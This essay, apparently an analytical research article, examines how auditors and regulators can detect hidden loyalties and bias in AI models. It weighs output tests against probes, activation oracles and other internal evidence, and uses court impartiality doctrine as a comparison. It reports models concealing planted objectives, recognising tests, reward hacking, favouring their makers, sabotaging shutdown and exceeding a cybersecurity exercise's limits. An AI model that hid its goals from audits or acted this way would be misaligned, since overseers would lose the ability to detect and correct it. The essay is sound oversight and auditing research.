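An auditor who looks for racial bias in a hiring model knows roughly what to test, because discrimination law lists the groups. Nobody has a list of the parties a model might secretly favour. The hiring model could favour graduates of its vendor's training course, or people who once worked for a certain bank, and perhaps only for senior jobs.

Courts rarely have this problem with judges, because a case has only a few named parties and a litigant who suspects the judge can look for a connection to one of them. A language model deals with any person or organisation its users mention, so a tester has no such short list to check.

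### Searching without a suspect

A paired test requires the auditor to decide what to change, so it may miss a loyalty to a party she didn't list. A long list also requires many tests. If she lists 500 parties a model might favour and 200 kinds of decision, she has 100,000 combinations to test, and 1,000 pairs for each makes 100 million pairs. Even if the model were completely impartial, about 5,000 combinations would look biased at the usual 5% threshold, though she could retest those or set a stricter threshold.

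She could instead send ordinary requests at random and read the answers. If the loyalty affects one request in 10,000, she has about a 90% chance of missing it in a sample of 1,000, and she would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one affected answer. She would then have to recognise that answer as biased. If it recommended one supplier over another, it would look innocent unless she swapped the suppliers' names and asked again.

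In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties in models and found that audits that looked only at the models' outputs missed them. Detection rates rose when auditors knew which party a model favoured, but they stayed low.

### Why a clean record may settle nothing

More tests make a search for hidden loyalty more thorough, but they may not help at all if the model conceals its loyalty. If model A favours nobody, and model B favours its developer but answers every test just as A would, an auditor who sees only the answers gets the same record from both. Any record that cleared A would also clear B, so the record can't establish that either model is free of a hidden loyalty.

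The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let *p* be the auditor's estimate, before any testing, that the model has a hidden loyalty, and let *m* be the chance that a model with such a loyalty would pass the whole audit. If models without one always pass, her estimate after a pass should be

*p*′ = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty. If the audit misses half of all loyal models, a pass lowers her estimate to about 5%. If loyal models conceal their loyalty perfectly, the audit misses all of them, and her estimate stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

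Hiding a loyalty perfectly would be hard for a model. Models recognise some tests, but nobody has shown that they recognise all of them, and a model with a loyalty might also reveal it by mistake. Output tests therefore still have some value despite the argument, but how much depends on *m*, which can't be determined from a clean record. A failed test is much more informative than a clean record, because one well-confirmed pattern of favouritism is enough to show that something is wrong.

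Internal evidence has an advantage here, in principle. A and B behave differently in some situation outside the tests, so if they run with the same instructions and tools, their weights must differ, even if no auditor ever sees the difference in behavior. But an auditor who has B's weights usually has no A to compare them with, and she doesn't know which of several billion numbers to look at.

### What regulators ask for and what tests can supply

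Seth and Sankarapu apply the concealment argument to regulation in their May 2026 paper. They point out that laws and policy frameworks increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but mostly accept behavioural tests and documents as evidence. Both work at Lexsi Labs, and readers may want to check whether the company sells the kind of evidence they recommend.

One survey of 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks calls an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile assurance may still be true. None of the seven frameworks examined closely gave outsiders enough access to check every kind of claim involved. The survey is a rough guide, because it used the original legal text for only four of the 21 and secondary sources for the rest.

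Seth and Sankarapu think output tests alone are enough to put limits on demographic bias, because an auditor can break a claim about such bias into parts and measure each one. They do not think these tests can rule out a hidden objective or deception.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't rest on logic alone. A developer could train a model to treat races equally only during audits, and the concealment argument would then apply to demographic bias too. This is less likely than ordinary, unconcealed bias, and Seth and Sankarapu also regard the harm from demographic bias as more moderate. Elsewhere they write that output tests are "often adequate" for demographic bias. That wording is better because a test that swaps only names can miss how a model reacts to languages and hobbies.

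They also don't think internal methods can rule out a hidden loyalty yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which developers would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an intervention that identifies which parts of the model matter, and a comparison of the model before and after the relevant training. An independent verifier would repeat the analyses in a secure computing environment and judge them against minimum standards that an independent body had set beforehand. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the analyses fell short of those standards.

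Someone might object that regulators already rely on testing for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that those products fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry. They take more seriously the objection that probes and interventions can also give misleading results, so their trial would replace one fragile assurance with another that only looks more scientific. They answer that agreement among three methods is less likely to be accidental. If the trial still failed, they would want governments to ask developers to make narrower claims.

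Another problem is that the trial accepts only claims that a verifier can check on prepared examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. "This model has no hidden loyalty" doesn't seem to fit, because the verifier would need examples of the loyalty to prepare the check. The trial could therefore produce better evidence about refusals without making the claim that most concerns Seth and Sankarapu any easier to verify.

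Probes have the same limitation. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, but the researchers knew which responses were deceptive. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would flag about 100 honest responses for every deceptive one it caught.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence. They would also revise it if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed output tests at distinguishing well-behaved models from sophisticated deceivers.

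### Finding planted objectives

Researchers can compare auditing methods by planting an objective in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades a model in training without doing what that system was meant to encourage. Three of four auditing teams found the objective.

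Seth and Sankarapu treat this as a success for internal evidence, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without them. But by their own account, the team without the tools also had no access to the training data, which can reveal an objective in plain English. The result therefore doesn't show how much the activations contributed. Reading a model's training data is like looking up a judge's former clients, in that it examines the model's past rather than its outputs or internals.

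In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would seldom admit to. Some were quirks of manner, such as flattery, and others were forms of partiality. One set of models subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

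The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Evidence it uses | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
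| The model continues plain text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | Outputs | 53.2% |
| The model completes an answer that the auditor began | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed in an "honest" direction | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used outputs, and each relied on a second language model to write a large and varied batch of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, they did no better than chatting.

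Tools that used activations helped on some models. On the group easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models that resisted questioning most firmly, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. No tool worked well on the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22% and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points.

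Audits of the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers show how an auditor might find a party she hadn't thought of. Plain chat rarely exposed the favouritism, and none of the internal tools helped. The tool that worked had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who said they worked for Anthropic, which gave the auditing agent a party to test. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

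Internal tools did better when the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using plain chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features for AI governance and regulation. Two of the output tools did better still, with 15 successes each.

Part of the trouble was that the agent used internal evidence badly. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The autoencoder gave a strong hint by finding features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing activations towards honesty often made the models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those faults. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need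 less help to use a tool well, so these results may understate what internal tools could do for a current model.

The benchmark has a more serious gap for anyone who wants to rule out a loyalty. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, or when it would be right to clear a model. They do give some idea of *m*. If an audit finds only 22% of hidden behaviours, an unsuccessful search should lower a 10% estimate that a model has a hidden loyalty to only about 8%, even if the audit never raises a false alarm. Real loyalties could also be harder to find than these planted behaviours, which were instilled by narrow training and may leave clearer traces than behaviours that emerge gradually.

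### Asking questions about activations

A probe can find only what its maker has examples of, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows whom the model favours. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies a more open-ended tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could ask the oracle what the suspect model is trying to achieve.

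They tested oracles on three kinds of model with a secret. The first gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method. The second obeyed coded instructions in its prompts without disclosing them, and the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier internal method. The third treated the user as a man, or as a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

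The comparison with output-only methods was closer. The best of these had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Oracles did at least as well as this simple method on two of the three kinds of secret, and worse on the third.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. From the oracle's answers, an auditing agent could typically identify the subject of the training, but not that the advice was bad. This was slightly better than the results from output-only methods. Knowing the subject would help someone looking for a hidden loyalty, but the method requires a copy of the model from before the training, which outsiders seldom have.

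Oracles often guess wrong, and their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. If an oracle answered that the hiring model favoured its vendor's graduates, the auditor could check this with paired résumés, but she would have little reason to believe an answer that the model favoured nobody.

### Assessments of Anthropic's models

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer because they had planted the loyalty themselves. Nobody can check a test of a commercial model against a known answer in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates as low the risk that the company's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or conduct at odds with what the developer intended. It gives the same rating to the risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered, which would presumably include a planted loyalty.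 The company's previous rating for misalignment was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

Two of the listed limitations matter for hidden loyalties. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and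 were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Their reasoning fits the concealment argument. A model that can't hide its goals well, or do much to advance them, is less dangerous whatever those goals are. That is a reasonable basis for calling the present risk low, but it weakens as models become more capable.

The review assesses Anthropic's argument and does not independently test its models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

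Outside evaluators have usually had more access to outputs than to internals. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and read its reasoning. It also had benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. That evaluation concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not its loyalties. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

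Anthropic uses internal evidence in its own assessments. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural audits. A judge then scored how strongly the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The link was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An auditor who read only the model's answers would probably have found fewer such cases.

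The 43% figure is a reason to trust the behavioural audits less, but it doesn't show how much less. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour when it suspects a test. The complaint seems fair. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might take a risk because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

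The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models knew they were in a test. The newer models would behave well in the exercise under either explanation, so repeating it unchanged would not settle the disagreement. Researchers could repeat it while suppressing the models' internal awareness of the test, much as OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested. If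 the misbehaviour returned, and the suppression had changed nothing else, better training could not be the whole explanation.

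## Do the reasons for judging by appearance apply to AI?

English judges gave several reasons for not investigating a colleague's state of mind. Such an investigation is difficult and intrudes on confidential deliberations, a biased judge may not know he is biased, a finding of bias harms his reputation, and public confidence matters whether or not he is biased. Most of these reasons are weaker for an AI system, though the concern for public confidence is almost as strong. The possibility of unconscious bias becomes a reason to examine the system's internal states.

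### Difficulty and secrecy

An engineer can copy a model, give the copy the same case a thousand times, change one fact or one activation, and compare the answers. She may not fully understand what she finds, and the benefit of looking inside the model depends on what she wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this benefit by simulating audits with different resources.

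In one simulation, an auditing network estimated the gap between a small program's average predictions for two groups. When the auditing network was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the program's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is just a difference between two averages of the program's outputs.

In another simulation, probes had to detect lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given 3,000 example replies but no activations averaged 0.90, while those given only 100 replies and activations from one layer averaged 0.92. But even the best-equipped probes averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from their training examples, against 0.99 on the familiar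 kind. Inspection has therefore reduced the courts' difficulty a good deal for familiar lies, but much less for kinds of lie that nobody has labelled yet.

The objection to intruding on deliberations mostly doesn't apply to AI. Jurors who expected an inspector to report their discussions might speak less freely, but a model computes the same activations whether or not anyone records them. However, if the developer then kept training the model until the inspector found nothing, this might hide a bias without removing it. A model also doesn't need the protection from pressure that France gives its judges, which shields them even from tests of their outputs. *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence* (Stolper, 2026) describes a French project that used machine learning to compare asylum decisions and found that certain judges had rejected most of their applicants. France responded by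 making it a crime to evaluate or predict the behaviour of individual judges.

Developers do have secrets of another kind. According to Goyal and colleagues, outsiders can use even ordinary queries to reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. These are good reasons to control who inspects a model and where, but not to keep everyone out. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that developers who withhold a model's internals allow more queries and provide more computing power instead. That would work better for measuring the gap between two groups than for detecting lies.

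### Unconscious bias and reputation

Lord Justice Devlin thought it pointless to question a magistrate who might be honestly mistaken about his own bias. The same objection applies to a model's account of itself, since Karvonen and Marks found cases where Claude changed its decision on a résumé when the applicant's name changed, but never mentioned race or gender. Stolper is more optimistic. She points out that language models can explain their "thinking" and list the factors behind a recommendation, and suggests that people could check these as they check a human's reasons. Such a check could show whether the reasons are good, but not whether they produced the answer.

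For a model, Devlin's argument favours inspecting the activations, since they are not a self-report, or at least running experiments in which someone changes a detail of the case and reruns it. A model's written reasoning is still worth reading because it occasionally reveals an improper influence, but reasoning that mentions none is very little evidence that there was none.

The courts' concern for reputation also matters less for AI. A juror or judge is usually not there to answer a finding of bias, but a finding against a model affects the reputation of its developer, which can respond through its lawyers and press office and can rerun the test.

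An individual can still be blamed for bias in an AI system. In February 2025, users discovered that the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. He said that xAI had reverted the change at once and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Fortune, 2025). Readers could see that the instructions favoured the company's owner, which was reason enough to object to them, even though they had no way to check who had known about them.

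### Why public confidence still matters

Anyone can understand the problem with a judge who owns shares in a company that is suing. But very few people can check a claim that race has no effect on a model's activations, so most will decide whether to believe it based on who made it.

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, draws on research by Tom Tyler and others into how people judge legal authorities. People care whether the authority gave them a say, treated them with respect, and seemed to be neutral and to have trustworthy motives. They are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. An internal audit could satisfy an expert that a hiring model is neutral, but it would not give a rejected applicant a say.

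### When a model grades its own work

Some arrangements, such as a model grading its own work, would trouble an informed observer who had never heard of activations. Researchers often have one language model grade the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to every question with the authorship hidden.

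For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is 4 − 3 = 1 place. Writing good answers doesn't raise this score, because every judge ranks the same text. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

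Self-preference may have little to do with loyalty. A model that has learned to prefer long, cautious answers will tend both to write them and to rank them highly. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by about 0.09 places, whereas loyalty to a name should have increased it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about earlier studies, comparing such a model to a writer who emulates an admired author. In its own experiments, however, models preferred whichever company the researchers said had made them, so identity can apparently matter when the question is about companies.

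AI judges also don't always show self-preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own. Finke and Casper used models to score how favourably other models wrote about AI companies, and found no sign that the judges favoured their own makers.

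Hiding the authors' names can prevent graders from favouring a name, but not from favouring a style. The obvious remedy is to have someone else decide, as courts do. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. The appearance standard gives sensible advice here without requiring anyone to find out why the models prefer their own answers. The standard doesn't prove that any particular grader was unfair, and the Claude model that graded Anthropic's test of political bias did not put Claude first.

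### When a model consults its owner

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on several other subjects.

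Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". It did not always search for Musk's posts. In a run that another user reported, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments.

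Grok's standing instructions did not mention Musk, and told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that xAI had not intended the behaviour. He thought that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, looked for Musk's because it had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. The company gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI had said on 13 July that a fix to the underlying model was also coming.

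An informed observer would surely have objected to the model's searches for Musk's views. Musk was not a party to the conflict, so the model resembled a judge who telephones the person who appointed him before ruling. The searches were visible on the screen, so users could spot the problem without examining the model's weights or guessing what xAI intended. But an instruction to the model could stop the searches without changing any bias in its weights, and the same observer would then see nothing wrong.

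Finke and Casper looked for bias that ordinary users would not notice. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 damaging news stories on those companies, using 25 question templates. They estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about that company, after allowing for differences between models, stories, questions and judges. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others.

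| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically clear, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. One story was about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. When the researchers asked Grok 4.3 how a user should change his dealings with xAI because of it, the model answered that no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency. The researchers chose this as an extreme example. The newest models from the four companies whose models showed partiality were the least partial. This could mean that developers are improving them, or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

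All seven companies have an interest in their own reputations, so someone who knew only this would suspect all seven. Tests show differences between their models, although the order depends on the test. When Betley and colleagues asked how likely an AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the prompt mentioned an investment in Anthropic than if it mentioned one in another company. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. But in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) found that models from every provider they tested ranked their own company's products too highly, by 0.2 places on average, and that OpenAI's models did so most.

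None of this shows why the partiality exists. Finke and Casper think a company might have deliberately trained the model to be partial, that the partiality might be a side effect of training on text by the company's employees, or that the model might have developed a goal of protecting its maker. A user who wants advice about a company can act on the finding without knowing which explanation is right, but someone who wants to fix the model or blame the developer needs to know more.

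### AI in the courtroom

The appearance standard may soon apply to AI directly, because judges have started to use AI. In 2024 a Dutch court said in its judgment that it had used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last. Stolper examines such cases under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She thinks European courts are unlikely to let AI decide cases alone, partly because of EU law. She worries more about a system that assesses evidence and recommends a result than about one that manages documents, as a clerk might.

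Stolper applies both of the Strasbourg court's approaches to AI. Under the subjective approach, a party would have to show that the system was biased, perhaps because it had learned from biased judgments or from the views of the people who labelled its training data. She thinks this would be even harder to prove than bias in a human judge, so she turns to the objective approach. Her choice seems right for a litigant, who has no access to the system, but less obviously right for a regulator who can rerun it.

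She thinks doubts could arise under the objective approach if the parties don't know that the judge used AI, if no judges helped develop the system, or if nobody independent has tested it. A rule that judges must follow the system's recommendations, or justify departing from them, would be worse still.

Her list is mostly about how courts use AI, but who supplies it matters too. Peluso Lopes gives the example of a company whose legal search tool leaves out a line of cases that went against its interests. A judge who relied on the tool would have no way to know that the cases were missing.

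The old difficulty of knowing what a judge was thinking also remains whenever a human makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, because the score was only one factor in the sentence. Peluso Lopes objects that nobody can tell how much a judge relied on the score. Even a thorough audit of COMPAS's internals would not show this.

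### Does AI need intentions to be biased?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer a different reason for judging AI from the outside: it has no intentions. Suppose a chatbot accuses a politician of crimes that never happened. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a program can't have such a state of mind, a rule that requires one might let everyone involved escape liability.

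Ayres and Balkin propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care, as they do with the makers of a defective product. They argue that the law considers what human speakers actually knew largely because people who feared liability for honest mistakes would say less. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not become cautious when threatened with a lawsuit.

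Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that AI conduct can sometimes count as intentional, citing experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They would let courts weigh a set of factors and treat such conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person.

Internal evidence doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions, just as an engineer can examine a failed brake without attributing intentions to it. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised a difference in activations, the racial gaps in hiring nearly closed, and that result means the same whether or not the model intended to discriminate. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with defective products allows for such evidence, since a court in a product case may well examine how the product works. They also think that developers have a duty to test their models thoroughly,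 which for some risks may require examining the internals.

Their objective standard also differs from an appearance standard. A court applying it considers whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer could fail that test with a model that looked fair to everyone, or pass it despite an obvious conflict of interest.

### Who audits, and who pays?

If most people have to take internal evidence on trust, the auditor's independence from the developer matters a great deal. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they want outsiders to test advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In practice, the developer often decides who can test them. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency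 concerns* (2026). The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but had not published it when more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked it to, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

An auditor with little access may also have to trust the developer's evidence. If the developer runs the auditor's queries and sends back the answers, it could replace an embarrassing answer with the model's answer to some other case. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues using small programs, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess which ones were false. Detection scores rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw number behind each answer, and by about another 0.11 when the auditor saw the internal layers as well. It is much harder to fake every number that should have led to an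 answer than to fake the answer alone.

Even a well-known outside investigation can be narrow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered.

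According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators stated that they took no payment from OpenAI and that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who can't examine the agents can weigh these statements when judging the findings, though they don't show that the findings were right.

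An evaluator who gets deep access by working inside a company can come to look like part of it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluation. The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's position that evaluators should hold no equity in the company would not cover a relationship like this.

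Nobody has shown that the relationship affects Accenture's judgement. But the Court of Appeal removed Dr Rowlatt and her two colleagues from a case because she had asked a consultancy about a part-time job, and Accenture has much more to lose. New York City already bars bias auditors who have a financial interest in the vendor. The case for such a rule is stronger when the auditor's evidence is activations the public will never see.

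## How should an overseer decide when the evidence conflicts?

An overseer is anyone who has to approve or refuse an AI system, such as a regulator or an employer choosing a hiring model. Even with an independent auditor and full access, the overseer may receive findings that conflict, such as the even pass rates and uneven competence estimate in the hiring example.

### Four possible results

A result is suspect if a test found signs of bias, and clean if it did not. When outputs and internals are both suspect, the model is probably biased, but the two findings may be unrelated. For example, the model might reject too many women while its internals differ by race. An intervention like Karvonen and Marks' can show whether the findings are related.

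When a model's outputs look suspect but its internals look clean, the alarm may be false, or the behaviour may be real but have a different cause from the one people assumed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Later work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. This explanation matters to whoever has to fix the model, but the sabotage is still a problem for anyone who needs to shut the model down.

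The inspector may also have used the wrong tool. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of their mortgage model with sparse autoencoders and found no features for race, even though their steering had reversed many of its decisions. A clean internal inspection is therefore a weak reason to excuse harmful outputs. If a sound paired test shows that a hiring model rejects more Malay women, those women have lost interviews, whatever inspectors find in the model's activations.

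When a model's outputs are clean but its internals look suspect, the internal difference could be a disposition to discriminate under other conditions, harmless information, or an artefact of the method. If the overseer suspects a hidden loyalty, the model may be concealing it, or a probe may have reacted to the subject of the text. Gupta and colleagues found that two deception probes often flagged honest material, such as an actor rehearsing a deceptive line or a translator translating one.

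If both results are clean, either the model is fine or both tests missed the problem.

### An invented example

Suppose that 5% of hiring models are biased, meaning that they would treat groups unequally in real use. (Fuentes and Mueller define the internal difference itself as the bias, so for them the only question would be whether the auditor had measured it correctly.) An output test catches 60% of the biased models and wrongly flags 5% of the unbiased ones. An internal test catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%.

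We assume for now that the tests make their errors independently, meaning that among biased models, failing one test doesn't change the chance of failing the other, and the same holds among unbiased models. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 models, of which 500 are biased.

| Result | Biased models | Unbiased models | Chance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 240 | 95 | 72% |
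| Only the output test flags it | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| Only the internal test flags it | 160 | 1,805 | 8% |
| Neither flags it | 40 | 7,220 | 0.6% |

The 240 in the top row is 500 × 0.6 × 0.8, the 95 is 9,500 × 0.05 × 0.2, and 240 out of 335 is 72%.

The internal test catches more biased models than the output test, but failing it is weaker evidence of bias. A biased model is 12 times as likely as an unbiased one to fail the output test (60% against 5%), but only four times as likely to fail the internal test (80% against 20%). Because unbiased models are so much more common, the internal test flags far more of them than biased ones. In the running example, failing the internal test and passing the output test raises a model's chance of being biased only from 5% to 8%, so about 11 out of 12 models with this pair of results would be unbiased.

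Now suppose the bias is so well hidden that the output test flags only 5% of biased models, the same share as among unbiased ones. Passing the test then provides no information, and the chance of bias in a model that passes it but has suspect internals rises to about 17%. This figure also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 1% of models had a hidden loyalty, an internal warning would raise the chance to about 4%.

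Independence is a strong assumption, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out about medical tests. An auditor might use the same résumés for both tests, and those written for one group might happen to describe slightly better qualifications. Unbiased models would then tend to fail both tests because of that difference in qualifications. If every unbiased model that failed the output test also failed the internal one, the top row would contain 475 unbiased models instead of 95, and the chance of bias when both tests flag a model would be 34%, not 72%. Using different material for the two tests makes such shared errors less likely.

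The error rates are uncertain too. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same set of answers in several ways, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model did the grading and whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. An overseer who receives a single error rate should ask how much it varies with details like these.

### Which evidence should decide?

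One option is to base the decision on the outputs. The overseer would then approve the hiring model and could defend that decision to rejected applicants in terms they can follow. Outsiders could also repeat the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues put behavioural evidence first in their audit procedure partly because outside auditors would otherwise depend on the developer's cooperation.

In the invented example, however, an overseer who followed this rule would approve 200 of the 500 biased models, or 475 if the bias were well hidden. The rule may be tolerable for ordinary hiring bias, which might show up later in the pass rates, but it is a bad way to screen for a hidden loyalty. Public confidence would also suffer if people discovered the loyalty and learned that the overseer had ignored a warning.

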